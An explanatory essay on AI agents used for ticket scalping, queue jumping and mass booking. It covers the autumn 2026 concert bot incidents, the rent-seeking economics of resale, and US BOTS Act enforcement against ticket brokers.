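# Should AI model providers stop customers from using agents for scalping, queue jumping and mass booking?

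## What is agentic rent-seeking, and who could stop it?

Rent-seeking means spending resources to capture existing value without adding to the total. Someone who buys a $155 concert ticket only to resell it for $400 captures part of what the seat was already worth to somebody else, without adding any seats. Agentic rent-seeking is rent-seeking done with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user, such as browsing a website, filling in a form and paying. Agents can buy concert tickets, hold restaurant tables and claim public appointments faster and in greater numbers than people can. Only some of these uses are illegal, and economists would not call all of them wasteful.

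Scalping, called touting in Britain, is much older than AI agents. It means buying scarce goods or places below what others would pay in order to resell them at a higher price. Shearer (2026), in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, describes large American ticket brokers as the online successors of street scalpers. They buy in volume the moment tickets go on sale and resell on platforms such as StubHub and SeatGeek. Shearer, who works on competition policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, estimates that brokers' resale and the platforms' service charges together add over $11 billion a year to the price of live events in the United States. The paper is a proposal for regulation, and its total includes the fees platforms charge on each purchase, so the scalpers' share is smaller than the total.

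A company other than the broker may now supply the software that reads the page and decides what to click. A model provider offers an AI model through an app, a programming interface (API) or a hosted agent. Its customer is the person or firm that uses the model, either directly or to build a product for others. A provider can therefore sometimes watch a purchase as it happens, and could refuse to take part. It is less clear whether it should, because scalpers use the same ability as a parent who wants one place in a swimming class.

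### Four kinds of use

Buying for resale depends on other people being willing to pay more than the price on the issuing site, which is the website of the seller, restaurant, clinic or public office that hands out the scarce places. For *Secondary ticketing market could earn an extra £24m from fans this summer*, the British consumer organisation Which? tracked listings for 66 artists on Viagogo and StubHub. It estimated that relisted tickets could bring in £24 million, including £6.6 million from Harry Styles concerts. The estimate is based on listings, and a listed ticket may sell for less or not at all.

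Queue jumping need not involve resale, since the user may want the place for a family holiday. An agent can watch a booking page day and night and take a place the second it opens, ahead of people who would have got it by setting an alarm. It may do this through constant monitoring and speed alone, or through circumvention, which means getting round a technical measure that the issuing site uses to enforce purchase limits or the order of a queue.

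A customer can also book many places and cancel most of them. If bookings are free or fully refundable, a diner can hold five tables for one evening and choose at the last minute, and a reseller can hold fifty and cancel the ones they can't sell. Nobody else can book those places in the meantime. Ticket sites that reserve seats while a buyer enters card details have a smaller version of this problem, because those seats are off sale even if the buyer never pays.

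The remaining kind is flooding a free registration or lottery with entries. If *N* honest people enter a draw for *K* places, each has a chance of *K*/*N*. An operator who adds *M* false entries cuts that chance to *K*/(*N* + *M*) and can expect to win *KM*/(*N* + *M*) places. When an entry takes almost no money or effort, the operator has little reason to stop adding them.

These uses overlap in practice, and all of them differ from simply using an agent to buy something. Some sellers want people to buy through agents. blooloop's *How Gateway Ticketing Systems is putting live ticket inventory into agentic commerce* (2026), a trade-press feature, describes a product that connects visitor attractions' live prices and availability to AI platforms, so that people can find and buy tickets there. An attraction with spare places has no reason to turn an agent away. Problems arise when places are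 scarce and the price or the rules make them available for less than some people would pay.

### The concert sales of autumn 2026

Three concert sales ran into trouble within about two weeks in October 2026, and between them they supply most of the recent numbers.

After selling out two evening shows at the T-Mobile Center in Kansas City, the country singer Garth Brooks added a November 7 matinee. Every seat cost $155, including taxes and fees, according to The Boot's *Garth Brooks Halts Ticket Sales for Upcoming Kansas City Show* (2026). A flat price leaves the widest resale margin on the best seats. When tickets went on sale through the ticketing company AXS on October 23, more than 90,000 users entered the queue. Automated traffic reportedly held tickets across the floor and the lower bowl, keeping them from legitimate buyers, according to Hypebot's *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts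 Are Getting Canceled* (2026). AXS and the venue shut down the sale. Brooks then cancelled the show, and fans who had bought tickets got refunds.

Brooks's team said that most of the 90,000 were bots. Neither Hypebot nor Y96.9's *Garth Brooks Explains Why His Show Was Canceled* (2026) explains how the team reached that estimate, and the length of the queue is weak evidence by itself. Holler reported that when the same tour's opening shows in Indianapolis went on sale, Brooks celebrated a queue of nearly 400,000 as a sign of demand. The Kansas City sale was different because seats were reportedly held and not released, and two companies with access to the traffic decided to stop selling.

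The singer RAYE was due to perform at the Royal Albert Hall in London, which holds about 5,000 people, and invited fans to register for a presale. The list reached 1.8 million names, or 360 for every place. kmfm's *Raye says Royal Albert Hall gig sign-up was 'overwhelmed' by ticket touts* (2026), republished from Sky News, quotes a statement in which she blamed scalpers "using AI bots to create hundreds of thousands of fake registrations". She dropped the presale before it opened, and her team began reviewing the list by hand to find people they believed were real fans.

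The number of false sign-ups among the 1.8 million is uncertain. RAYE wrote of hundreds of thousands, while according to the Sky News text most of the sign-ups were bots, which would mean more than 900,000. If her team had drawn 5,000 names at random, with one place for each, an operator behind 300,000 false entries could have expected about 830 places, and one behind 900,000 could have expected 2,500, half the hall. On either count, at least several hundred thousand people seem to have wanted a seat, and nearly all of them would have missed out even without bots.

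Two weeks later, on October 28, the ticketing company Gigantic halted a presale for the British singer Sam Fender's homecoming at St James' Park in Newcastle. Catlin (2026), in *'Sophisticated Bot Attack' Derails Hometown Concert Presale for Major British Rock Star*, quotes the company as reporting an "unusually high volume of suspicious activity" and says it decided to block what it called malicious traffic. According to Hypebot, the activity caused technical errors. Fender had recently objected in public to his own tour's prices and promised to lower them, which would help fans but also resellers, unless something else stopped them. Lind (2026), in *Sam Fender Pre-Sale Delayed After 'Sophisticated Bot Attack'*, reports that presales for the tour's other cities, including London, Manchester and Dublin, did not appear to have the same trouble. Since the artist and tour were the same, the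 cause was probably specific to Newcastle, such as the operators' choice of target or the strength of one ticketing site's defenses.

The Royal Albert Hall said it had blocked more than 38 million bot requests in 24 hours. *The bots are stealing the last human part of music* (Anderson, 2026), an opinion piece, cites British government research in which one ticketing platform blocked more than 40 million bot attempts in a month. A request is one message from a computer to a website, so these figures count traffic, not scalpers or lost tickets. A single program that tries ten times a second makes 864,000 requests in a day, so 44 such programs would account for the Royal Albert Hall's figure.

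None of the reports on the three concerts identifies a model, an agent product or a provider. Brooks and Gigantic did not mention AI. RAYE did, but the coverage does not explain how her team knew, and "AI bots" could mean several things: agents that filled in the form one entry at a time, a model that invented plausible names for an ordinary program to submit, or ordinary programs labelled as AI. Sky News describes a scalper bot as software that buys tickets faster than human users, which was true of such programs long before language models existed. The incidents are good evidence that automated demand can now stop a sale, but nothing in them indicates that any provider's model took part, and a provider can only block what passes through its own systems.

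### Campsites and other bookings

The best recent evidence on campsites is an experiment by the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail, which tried using an AI bot to wait in line for a booking. According to Isaacs (2026) in *The AI in the line*, an interview published by McMaster University's business school, the newspaper found it remarkably easy to get a high-demand booking as soon as it became available. This tells us more about how easy the practice is than how common it is. Isaacs gives no success rate or number of attempts, so the account shows little more than that someone who isn't a professional scalper can get a booking this way.

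Keiwan Wind, the assistant professor of information systems whom Isaacs interviewed, said there is not yet good evidence on how widely agents are used for reservations such as campsites, swimming lessons or summer camps. Wind took the experiment as a sign of how far the barrier to entry has fallen. The same caution should apply to restaurant tables, driving tests and visa appointments. As with campsites, these bookings are worth automating because places are few, booking is cheap or free, and new slots and cancellations appear online when most people are not looking. But the concert figures cannot be used as evidence for these bookings, because a stadium sale concentrates demand into a few minutes and draws professional brokers, while a test centre releases places in ones and twos all year round.

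Wind worries more about what happens if the practice spreads. First-come, first-served booking systems already favour people with flexible hours and fast internet, and agents would widen that advantage. They would also weaken the protection that distance used to give local people. A campground may be cheap because people nearby have low incomes, and an agent can find it for a wealthier household anywhere. Once some families use agents, others may feel that they have to, until an agent becomes almost necessary to get a place. This is one scholar's forecast, but it describes a harm that many households could cause by each acting reasonably, without any scalpers.

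### What an agent adds to a script

A conventional ticket bot is a script, a list of fixed instructions that a programmer has written for a particular website. It loads a known address, finds a button by its label in the page's code, fills in a name and card number, and submits the form. This takes a fraction of a second, and running a thousand copies costs very little. But if the site renames the button, adds a step or includes an unexpected question, the script stops working until somebody repairs it.

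An agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model receives the user's goal and the text or a picture of the page, then chooses an action such as clicking or typing. The software carries out the action, and the model receives the new page. Because the model interprets each page afresh, it can handle a layout it has never met, and nobody has to program it for the site. It can fill in forms that differ from one clinic or campground to the next, and write answers to open questions such as why the applicant wants to attend. According to Wind, work that used to take considerable programming skill increasingly takes only a description of the task.

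This flexibility makes agents slower and more expensive to run than scripts, since the model has to run before every step. When stadium seats sell out in two minutes, a well-maintained script will usually beat an agent. Agents are more useful for checking many small sites with different forms for cancellations, which may appear at four in the morning. Writing a script for just one such site, such as a municipal swimming pool's, would not have been worth a programmer's time.

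There is also a hybrid, in which a customer asks a model to write a script and then runs it without the model. This would be harder for providers to police, because they would handle only one request for help with code, perhaps an innocent-looking one, and none of the ten thousand bookings that followed.

Bulk buying also requires identities, phone numbers, payment cards and money, which a model does not supply. Most ticket sites tie purchases to an account, limit the tickets per account and ask for a payment card, and many send a code to a phone. An agent can type in these details, but somebody has to obtain them and pay for the tickets. Alston (2026), in *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes*, reports that the US Justice Department alleges that the broker REPS & Company used bots and thousands of accounts to get past ticket limits, and spent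 more than $1.3 billion on tickets. The tours involved include Beyoncé's Renaissance tour of 2023, which took place before the large providers sold agents that could operate a browser. If the allegations are right, bulk buying on that scale did not require such agents.

Agents therefore help amateurs more than professionals. A professional broker who already has accounts, cards and programmers gains some convenience, while an amateur with one account and one card becomes able to compete for places around the clock. When registration is free and requires only an email address, the amateur can begin to act like a professional, because extra accounts are easy to create and no cards are needed.

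### One purchase, from the customer to the regulator

Suppose a reseller wants forty seats at a concert where every seat costs the same and the site allows four tickets per account. The reseller needs ten accounts and probably ten cards. The reseller also subscribes to a shopping assistant that a small software firm built on a large provider's model.

Only the reseller knows from the start what the tickets are for. The app developer, a small software firm, knows the next most, because it has the instructions and the ten logins and knows that all ten belong to one subscriber. It could limit each subscriber to one account per ticket site, but it would risk losing the subscription.

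The model provider handles each step of the purchase, because the agent has to send the page to the model to choose its next click. The provider can therefore see what is happening on the screen, but it has little information about who is behind the purchase. It may know only the software firm, its direct customer, and ten purchases of four tickets can look like ten families. If the reseller used the provider's own hosted agent, the provider would also run the browser and know the subscriber. If the software firm had built its product on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing its use, no model provider would be involved. A block by one provider may therefore lead to displacement, in which blocked customers move to another provider, an open-weight model or ordinary scripts.

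The agent's requests then travel to the ticket site, often through a network company that the site pays to filter its traffic. This company can compare the origin and timing of requests across many websites, but it knows little about the person who instructed the agent. When the agent pays, the card companies learn who holds each card, which merchant is charging it and how much, but not normally whether the buyer means to attend.

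The issuing site has the most direct control, since it sets the price, the limit per account and the release time. It can screen buyers before the sale. Garth Brooks urged fans in Denver to join Ticketmaster's virtual waiting room early because, he said, this helps the company block bots. The site can also halt the sale, as AXS and Gigantic did, or cancel tickets afterwards. Hypebot's *Ticketmaster cancels Oasis tickets, fans 'crushed'* reports that buyers for the band's 2025 tour received emails saying that bots had bought their tickets and that the tickets were void. Some sources put the number of buyers in the thousands, and some of the buyers protested that they were ordinary fans. If they were right, their purchases were false positives, honest uses that a detector wrongly flags as abuse.

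Once the forty seats appear on a resale market, the reseller's purpose is clear. The market can see the asking price, which account will receive the money, and whether one seller is offering seats all over the hall. It also typically earns a fee when they sell. The regulator usually gets involved last, but it can demand records from every company in the chain and combine them. In the United States it can enforce the BOTS Act of 2016, which forbids circumventing the security measures of online ticket sellers.

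Wind compares this with a physical queue, where one person holding 200 places for a reseller would attract attention immediately. Online, the same conduct is spread across accounts and servers, and each company handles only part of it. Other uses involve fewer companies than ticket resale does. No card company handles a free registration, and no resale market is involved when an agent books a campsite for its own user. In those cases, the only businesses that handle the request are the app developer, the model provider, the issuing site and any network company the site has hired.

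## When does automated buying waste resources, and when does it only change who gets them?

A company that blocks a reseller's agent may prevent three effects. Reselling moves money to the reseller from buyers, or from an artist who chose to charge less than the market would bear. It may also move the ticket or booking to someone who values it more. And the reseller, its rivals and the issuing site all spend time, computing power and money on the contest. Economists count only that spending as waste, because the same resources could have produced something else.

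Suppose a broker spends $30 on software and accounts to win the $155 seat, then resells it for $400. Without the broker, the seat would have gone to Ann, a fan willing to pay up to $200. Ben, who was at work when the sale opened, would pay up to $450 and buys it from the broker. Ann loses a bargain worth $45 to her, Ben gains one worth $50, and the broker makes $215. Together they are $220 better off, because the seat is worth $250 more to Ben than to Ann and getting it to him used up $30. The $245 markup doesn't affect this total, because Ben pays it to the broker.

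Now suppose that Ben was free that morning and would have bought the seat himself for $155 if the broker had not bought it first. He is $245 worse off, the broker is $215 better off, and the remaining $30 is wasted. The resale price and the broker's profit are the same in both cases, so we cannot use either figure to judge whether the resale did any good.

### From theft to import licences

The distinction between a transfer and the resources spent competing for it goes back to Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted in a 2008 collection). Economists had been measuring the harm done by monopolies and finding surprisingly little. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls two estimates for the United States, 0.07 and 0.01 percent of gross national product.

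Those estimates counted a monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from customers, not a loss to society. Tullock objected that firms pay to obtain such profits. If a firm can earn an extra $100 by spending $99 to drive out its rivals, it will do so, and its books will show a profit of only $1. Similarly, a thief gains what the victim loses, but thieves also invest in stealing and potential victims invest in preventing it. In ticketing, brokers pay for software and ticket sites pay for filters to stop it.

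Krueger named the practice rent-seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). Her main example was the import licence, which is valuable wherever a government restricts imports. When officials allocated licences in proportion to factory capacity, as they did in India, a firm could get more by building capacity it didn't otherwise need. When they divided licences among all applicants, too many small importers went into business. RAYE's presale list similarly gave people a reason to sign up under false names.

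Krueger estimated that rents equaled 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone equaled about 15 percent of Turkey's national product in 1968. In an encyclopedia entry on rent-seeking, Henderson notes that Krueger did not estimate how much of this value people used up competing for it. He adds that Tullock later took the tentative view that spending on rent-seeking in democracies is not very large. Waste is also hard to measure in ticket resale, because anyone can look up a markup but only the brokers know their costs.

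### Ten resellers and one block of tickets

Tullock later put the contest into a formula, and Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, works through its consequences. Suppose that *n* resellers compete for a block of tickets, and that the winner will make a profit of *R* before counting the cost of competing. Each attempt costs *c*, whether or not it succeeds. A reseller's chance of winning equals that reseller's share of all attempts. A reseller who makes *x* attempts while the others together make *S* can therefore expect a profit of

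*Rx*/(*x* + *S*) − *cx*

Another attempt is worth making as long as it adds more to the expected prize than it costs, so the reseller stops at the point where *RS*/(*x* + *S*)² = *c*. If all the rivals are alike, *S* equals (*n* − 1)*x*, and each of them makes

*x* = (*n* − 1)*R*/(*n*²*c*)

attempts. Multiplying by the cost of an attempt and the number of rivals gives total spending of *R*(*n* − 1)/*n*. The cost of an attempt has cancelled out.

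Suppose ten rivals compete for a prize of $100,000, about what a broker would make by buying 408 seats at $155 and reselling them at $400. At one cent an attempt, each rival makes 900,000 attempts and spends $9,000 for a one-in-ten chance, leaving an expected profit of $1,000. Together they make 9 million attempts and spend $90,000. If better software cuts the cost to a tenth of a cent, they make 90 million attempts and still spend $90,000. They would all save money by agreeing to stay at the old number of attempts, but any one of them could then gain by breaking the agreement.

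Cheaper agents therefore leave the resellers' total waste unchanged but multiply the load on the issuing site, which has to answer or block every request. Suppose each request costs the site a hundredth of a cent. When the resellers' cost per request falls from one cent to a tenth of a cent, the site's bill rises from $900 to $9,000. If their cost fell to a hundredth of a cent, the site's bill would reach $90,000, as much as the resellers spend.

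Sites can also fail under the load. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) found that resale had made glitches more likely in Ticketmaster's high-demand sales, although it blamed dated technology for the crashes when Taylor Swift's Eras Tour went on sale. When Garth Brooks cancelled his Kansas City matinee, nobody used the seats, and that loss may well have exceeded anything the bots' operators spent.

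*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulation of this kind of congestion in a different market, where customers look for contractors. When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48 percent to 2 percent, and net welfare dropped by 88 percent. The rate would have been nearly 10 percent if contractors had sent as many replies as before, so the extra requests also reduced the number of replies. Adding prices to the simulation recovered most of the loss. The size of these effects depends on how much traffic the simulated contractors could handle, and it would be a mistake to apply the 88 percent to ticket sales.

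The contest model assumes that a fixed number of rivals know what the prize is worth, value it equally and care only about expected profit. It also assumes that every attempt costs the same, that the site does not limit attempts, and that the chance of winning rises in proportion to attempts. The last assumption fits a flooded draw better than a sale where the fastest request always wins. Corchón also gives a version with an exponent, ε, for how strongly extra attempts improve the odds. For values of ε up to one, total spending is ε*R*(*n* − 1)/*n*. If ε is one half, the ten rivals spend $45,000 in total. If ε is zero, as in a draw that enforces a limit of one entry per person, extra attempts achieve nothing and nobody pays for them.

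Cheap agents may also attract new rivals. Corchón considers people who can either join the contest or earn money elsewhere. If their odds of winning are proportional to their spending, they keep joining until a contestant's expected profit, *R*/*n*², falls to what they could earn elsewhere. With a prize *R* of $100,000, ten people compete if each could earn $1,000 elsewhere. If amateurs can leave an agent running overnight and would do it for $10, a hundred compete, and they spend $99,000 between them.

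Total spending falls when one reseller has much better technology than the others. Suppose one of the ten pays a hundredth of a cent per attempt and the other nine pay a cent. Corchón's formula for unequal rivals gives the first a 99 percent chance of winning, and the others nearly give up.

| Rivals for a $100,000 prize | Cost of an attempt | Total attempts | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, all alike | 1 cent | 9 million | $90,000 |
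| 10, all alike | 0.1 cent | 90 million | $90,000 |
| 10, all alike | 0.01 cent | 900 million | $90,000 |
| 100, all alike | 1 cent | 9.9 million | $99,000 |
| 1 cheap, 9 expensive | 0.01 cent and 1 cent | about 10 million | about $2,000 |

Agents that help amateurs catch up with professionals could therefore increase waste. A broker with a large technical lead takes a lot of value from others but wastes little. If agents gave the other nine the same low cost, the contest would be more equal, but spending would rise from $2,000 to $90,000 and the site would receive 90 times as many requests.

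### Resale at 56 rock concerts

The most useful evidence on how far real ticket buyers behave like these rivals predates AI agents. In *Resale and Rent-Seeking*, Leslie and Sorensen (2014) estimated both the gain from moving rock-concert tickets to people who value them more and the resources used up in competing to buy them first.

*The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale* (Leslie and Sorensen, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, matched Ticketmaster's records for 56 large concerts in the summer of 2004, covering just over a million tickets, with resales on eBay and StubHub. About 5 percent of the tickets were resold on those two sites, at an average markup of 41 percent. But 26 percent of the resold tickets went for less than face value, and ordinary consumers, rather than brokers, made 46 percent of the resales.

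In the model, consumers and brokers first play an "arrival game", in which they decide how much effort to put into being early. They then choose whether to buy at the original price or wait for the resale market, where ticket holders can sell to people who did not buy the first time. Leslie and Sorensen could not observe effort, so they inferred it partly from how quickly tickets sold. The median concert sold only a quarter of its capacity on the first day, which would be odd if being early took no effort.

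The published paper estimates that resale increased allocative efficiency, roughly the total value of the seats to the people who end up with them, by 5 percent on average. Extra effort in the original sale and transaction costs in the resale market together cancelled a third of this gain, so effort alone cancelled less than a third. The 2010 version estimated the combined loss at about half of the gain. The estimate evidently depends a good deal on how the market is modelled, but both versions found a net gain from resale.

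According to the 2010 version, total surplus would rise by nearly 11 percent if resale had no transaction costs, but resellers would take more surplus than they created, and the people who attended the concerts would be worse off.

One of the study's findings may not hold if agents do the buying. Fans who were willing to pay the most also tried hardest to get tickets, so the original sale allocated seats much better than a random draw would have. If everyone's agent tries equally hard for a few cents, effort no longer separates devoted fans from mildly curious ones. More tickets would then have to be reallocated through resale, and the sites that issue tickets would have to handle far more traffic. We can't determine from the 2004 data which effect would be larger.

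### What the $11 billion measures

Shearer's estimate of over $11 billion a year measures extra costs to fans, not wasted resources. Axios' *Ticketing fees and resale upcharges cost fans $11.3 billion, Vanderbilt finds* (2026) divides it into $6.8 billion in excess platform fees and $4.5 billion in inflated resale prices. The resale figure is net of savings. Shearer calculates that fans paid $4.9 billion above face value and saved $414 million when brokers sold below it.

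Fans paid these amounts and somebody else received them. In the contest model, the $4.5 billion is roughly the prize. Resellers may use up most of it in competing, as ten equal rivals would, or very little, as a dominant broker would. The estimate doesn't measure how much they use up. Platform fees are also a transfer insofar as they exceed the cost of running the platform. High prices can cause waste, but only indirectly, for instance when a broker asks too much and the seat stays empty.

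Shearer also argues that brokers are inefficient. In most markets a high price encourages suppliers to produce more. Here the broker collects it, so the artist gets no extra reward for playing another night. Each resale also adds a second processing fee and has to cover the broker's overhead and profit. The overhead is a real cost, which the benefit of a better allocation of seats may or may not outweigh, while the profit is another transfer.

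Shearer doubts that resale improves the allocation, because it often moves tickets to wealthier fans rather than to those who value them most. This disagreement with Leslie and Sorensen is mainly about what "value" means. They measured it by willingness to pay, which depends on how much money people have as well as how much they want to go.

### The case for resale

In *State Regulation of the Resale Ticket Market*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, Moss (2026) defends resale against proposed price caps. Artists often set prices too low to balance supply and demand, and organisers reserve between 20 and more than 50 percent of the tickets for the biggest acts for sponsors, the media, fan clubs and others. Resale gives people who missed the original sale another chance. It also works as insurance, because buyers who fall ill or have to work can recover their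 money, and it lets people buy tickets for less when demand is weak. Moss also worries that Ticketmaster, which handles about 80 percent of primary ticketing, would face even less competition without independent resale sites.

Much of this supports allowing resale more than it supports buying hundreds of tickets by machine. Shearer's proposal would still let fans resell at up to face value, so they would keep most of the insurance that resale provides. Brokers help latecomers only if the tickets would have sold out quickly anyway. When brokers buy all the tickets on a site in two minutes, many fans are too late only because the brokers bought so fast.

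But a face-value cap would also prevent some of the exchanges that produced the gain in Leslie and Sorensen's study, and Shearer's total doesn't include that loss. Someone who holds a $155 ticket and would quite enjoy the concert has no reason to sell it for $155, even to a person who would pay $450.

### Fairness where nothing is wasted

Organisers sometimes set low prices because they care who gets in. The Congressional Research Service's *Tickets for Live Entertainment Events* (2025) lists several motives for underpricing, including protecting an artist's reputation, selling more merchandise and attracting fans across income levels. A reseller who buys cheap tickets and resells them for as much as buyers will pay defeats the attempt to reach poorer fans, even if the reseller spends nothing on competing for the tickets and every seat goes to someone who would pay more for it.

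The objection is stronger for free public services. Suppose a consulate offers free visa appointments. A cleaner who needs to visit a dying parent can afford $50 for an early date, while a tourist with flexible plans can afford $300. Few people would call it an improvement to move the appointment from the cleaner to the tourist, although it is a gain of $250 when measured by willingness to pay. Governments often make such services free so that money will not decide who gets them, and the consulate doesn't receive the $300.

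A reseller has no authority to replace the consulate's rule with a price, even if queues are also unfair. Unfair queues are a good reason for the consulate to allocate its appointments better.

### Sorting the uses

A rough test is to compare what happens when the automated buyer takes part with what would have happened otherwise, ignoring payments that merely move money from one person to another. The gains are filled places that would have stayed empty, places that go to people who value them more, and time saved. The losses are the resources that competing buyers and sites use up, the extra effort that other buyers have to make, and any places that end up empty. A use is useful if the gains are clearly larger, wasteful if the losses are clearly larger, and merely redistributive if both are small. The test measures value by willingness to pay, so it cannot settle questions of fairness.

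If a family's agent books a campsite after a cancellation at four in the morning, and the campsite would otherwise have stayed empty that night, the agent has been useful. LaMontagne describes the general benefit in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, an article for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. When legwork takes almost no effort, people can do things that previously weren't worth the trouble. If another family would have booked the campsite at breakfast, the agent has mostly changed who goes camping. If a hundred families have agents that each check once a second, the booking website receives 8.64 million requests a day for the same campsite, which is wasteful even though no family has behaved unreasonably.

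Bulk buying of concert tickets mainly changes who gets them. Whether it also produces a net gain or loss depends on how much buyers spend competing for the tickets. In the example with 408 seats, ten equal rivals spend $90,000, so the new holders would have to value each seat about $220 more than the original buyers for society to break even. With one dominant broker, about $5 more per seat would be enough. Leslie and Sorensen's result suggests that resale at least broke even in 2004, when many resellers were ordinary fans and competing harder for tickets usually meant giving up more of their own time. It is much less certain that resale would break even after a sale with millions of automated requests.

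When a reseller holds fifty restaurant tables and sells thirty of them for $40 each, the $1,200 is a transfer from diners to the reseller. Whether resources are wasted depends on what happens to the other twenty tables. If the reseller releases them two days ahead and the restaurant fills them, little is lost. If the reseller cancels an hour before dinner and fifteen stay empty, the restaurant wastes the staff time and food it had ready for those tables, while people who wanted them eat somewhere else.

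Driving tests are the hardest of the four cases. An operator who claims free test slots in bulk and cannot sell them all leaves examiners idle, which is clearly wasteful. But an operator who sells every slot, at almost no cost, to learners who all turn up wastes very little. Under the test for waste, this would count as redistributive, and any objection would have to rest on fairness alone.

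## Which of these uses are already illegal?

Whether a purchase is legal has little to do with whether it wastes resources. An American broker who gets past a ticket site's purchase limit breaks federal law even if every seat ends up with someone who values it more. An operator who books a month of free campsites and leaves half of them empty may break only the campground's rules. Model providers generally ban illegal uses of their products, so their bans already cover any of these uses that break the law.

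### What the BOTS Act forbids

The U.S. Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, in December 2016. The act forbids circumventing ticket access control measures, and it also forbids some sales of tickets obtained that way.

The ban on circumvention protects technological measures that a ticket issuer uses online to enforce a posted purchase limit or the posted order of buying. It doesn't cover a secret limit, or a request in the terms of sale that the issuer has no technical means of enforcing.

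Those means can be very simple. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the Act. Its brief in a case against Ticketmaster, *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), argues that a drop-down menu that stops at the ticket limit is enough, because nobody can exceed the limit without getting round the menu. On that reading, a fan who borrows a sister's account to buy two extra tickets for friends has also circumvented the menu.

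Circumvention can be illegal even if nobody buys anything. Bots that held seats without paying, as reportedly happened in the Garth Brooks sale, would violate the Act if they got past a limit or a queue to do so. Automation alone is legal. An agent that checks a page all night and buys two tickets in its user's own name, within the limit, has not circumvented anything, even if no human could have been as fast. Puzzles meant to keep software out are a harder case. An agent that solves one probably breaks the law if the site uses the puzzle to protect the queue, but the Act may not apply if the site uses it only to reduce the load on its servers.

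The rule on sales covers anyone who sells or offers such a ticket if they took part in the circumvention, could control it, or knew or should have known about it. A reseller who buys tickets cheaply from a bot operator without asking how they were obtained could therefore be liable.

The Act covers only tickets to concerts, plays, sports and similar scheduled events that are open to the public, in venues that hold more than 200 people, and whose marketing or ticket sales cross state lines. It doesn't cover a comedy club with 150 seats, or campsites, restaurant tables, driving tests and visa appointments. The Act defines a ticket to include an entitlement to buy one later, such as a presale code. If an American artist ran a presale like RAYE's and enforced a limit of one registration per person, the Act might cover someone who registered many times. The defendant could reply that the Act protects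 limits on purchases, and that a free registration is not a purchase.

The Act exempts people who create or use software to investigate violations or to do security research. The FTC and state officials can enforce it, but fans, artists and ticket sites cannot sue under it. To collect civil penalties, the FTC has to show that a violator knew the conduct was unlawful or that the circumstances fairly implied that knowledge.

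### "Any person", with or without bots

In August 2025, the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, under the BOTS Act. It alleged that the company had used thousands of accounts to buy at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year, for nearly $57 million. The company replied that it did not use bots, so the Act did not apply.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected this argument on April 28 in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026). Chief Judge George L. Russell III noted that the relevant section never uses the word "bots" and applies to "any person" who circumvents a protected measure. He reasoned that the harm could come from bots, from the people who write their code, or from people who work together to do what bots would otherwise do. Senators Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the law, and Ben Ray Luján had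 told the court that they never understood it to apply only to bots.

Key Investment also argued that Ticketmaster condoned its purchases. Russell answered that the Act applies no matter how strictly a ticket issuer enforces its own policies, and he left the question of what Ticketmaster had encouraged for later in the case. He also rejected claims that the Act was too vague to give fair warning and that the FTC was using it to claim power over a major economic question without clear permission from Congress.

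The judge has only refused to dismiss the case, and the FTC still has to prove its allegations. At this stage a judge must assume that the allegations are true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation. According to TheWrap's *Feds Sue Maryland Ticket Reseller Over Price-Gouging Scheme for Taylor Swift*, Key Investment called the agency's interpretation "flawed" and maintained that its practices were lawful and standard in the industry. The alleged size of the operation is also unclear. The figure in the opinion is more than 107,265 tickets over fourteen months, less than a third of the number in the FTC's announcement, and there is no explanation of the difference in either document.

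If other courts agree with Russell, it won't matter whether an AI agent counts as a bot. The FTC would have to prove that the customer got around a limit, but not what kind of software they used. Customers could not escape the Act by showing that their agents click and type like people.

### Accounts and hired workers

Enforcement has been rare. The FTC brought its first cases under the Act in January 2021, against three New York brokers. They agreed to penalties of more than $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest.

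A proposed settlement in 2026 would give another broker a larger penalty reduction. The FTC accused Elite Events and Tickets, which also traded as Smart Scalpers, of getting past purchase limits at more than 2,400 events. The settlement would impose more than $10.7 million in penalties on the company and its two owners but suspend all except $300,000, less than 3 percent, because they cannot pay. They would owe the full amount if they have lied about their finances. According to the FTC, the owners boasted about their circumvention software in a television documentary in April 2025.

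The third recent case is by far the largest. On October 15, 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department sued REPS & Company, the San Diego broker accused of buying 18.5 million tickets. *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026) reports that the alleged purchases covered at least 83,500 events since 2022, roughly 220 tickets per event, and earned at least $120.8 million in profit. Alston reports that the suit also names three executives and that REPS resold through StubHub, SeatGeek and Vivid Seats. The government has not yet proved any of this in court.

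Most of the alleged methods are old-fashioned. REPS hired workers in the Philippines and wrote them a troubleshooting guide, the "Error Bible", for getting round Ticketmaster's restrictions. Elite Events employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, whom the FTC calls "agents". They used browsers that can keep several separate sessions open, and proxy services that made purchases appear to come from different places. Key Investment allegedly had more than 13,000 accounts, including hundreds bought from strangers. It also allegedly used SIM boxes, which hold many SIM cards, to receive the codes that Ticketmaster sends to buyers' phones.

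The examples in the complaints show what the extra accounts were for.

| Broker and concert | Limit per buyer | Accounts | Tickets | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Investment: Taylor Swift, March 2023 | 6 | 49 | 273 | 5.6 |
| Key Investment: Bruce Springsteen, September 2023 | 4 | 277 | 1,530 | 5.5 |
| Elite Events: Metallica, at Virginia Tech | 6 | 75 | 277 | 3.7 |
| REPS: Beyoncé, October 2023 | 4 to 8 | about 1,300 | 7,624 | 5.9 |

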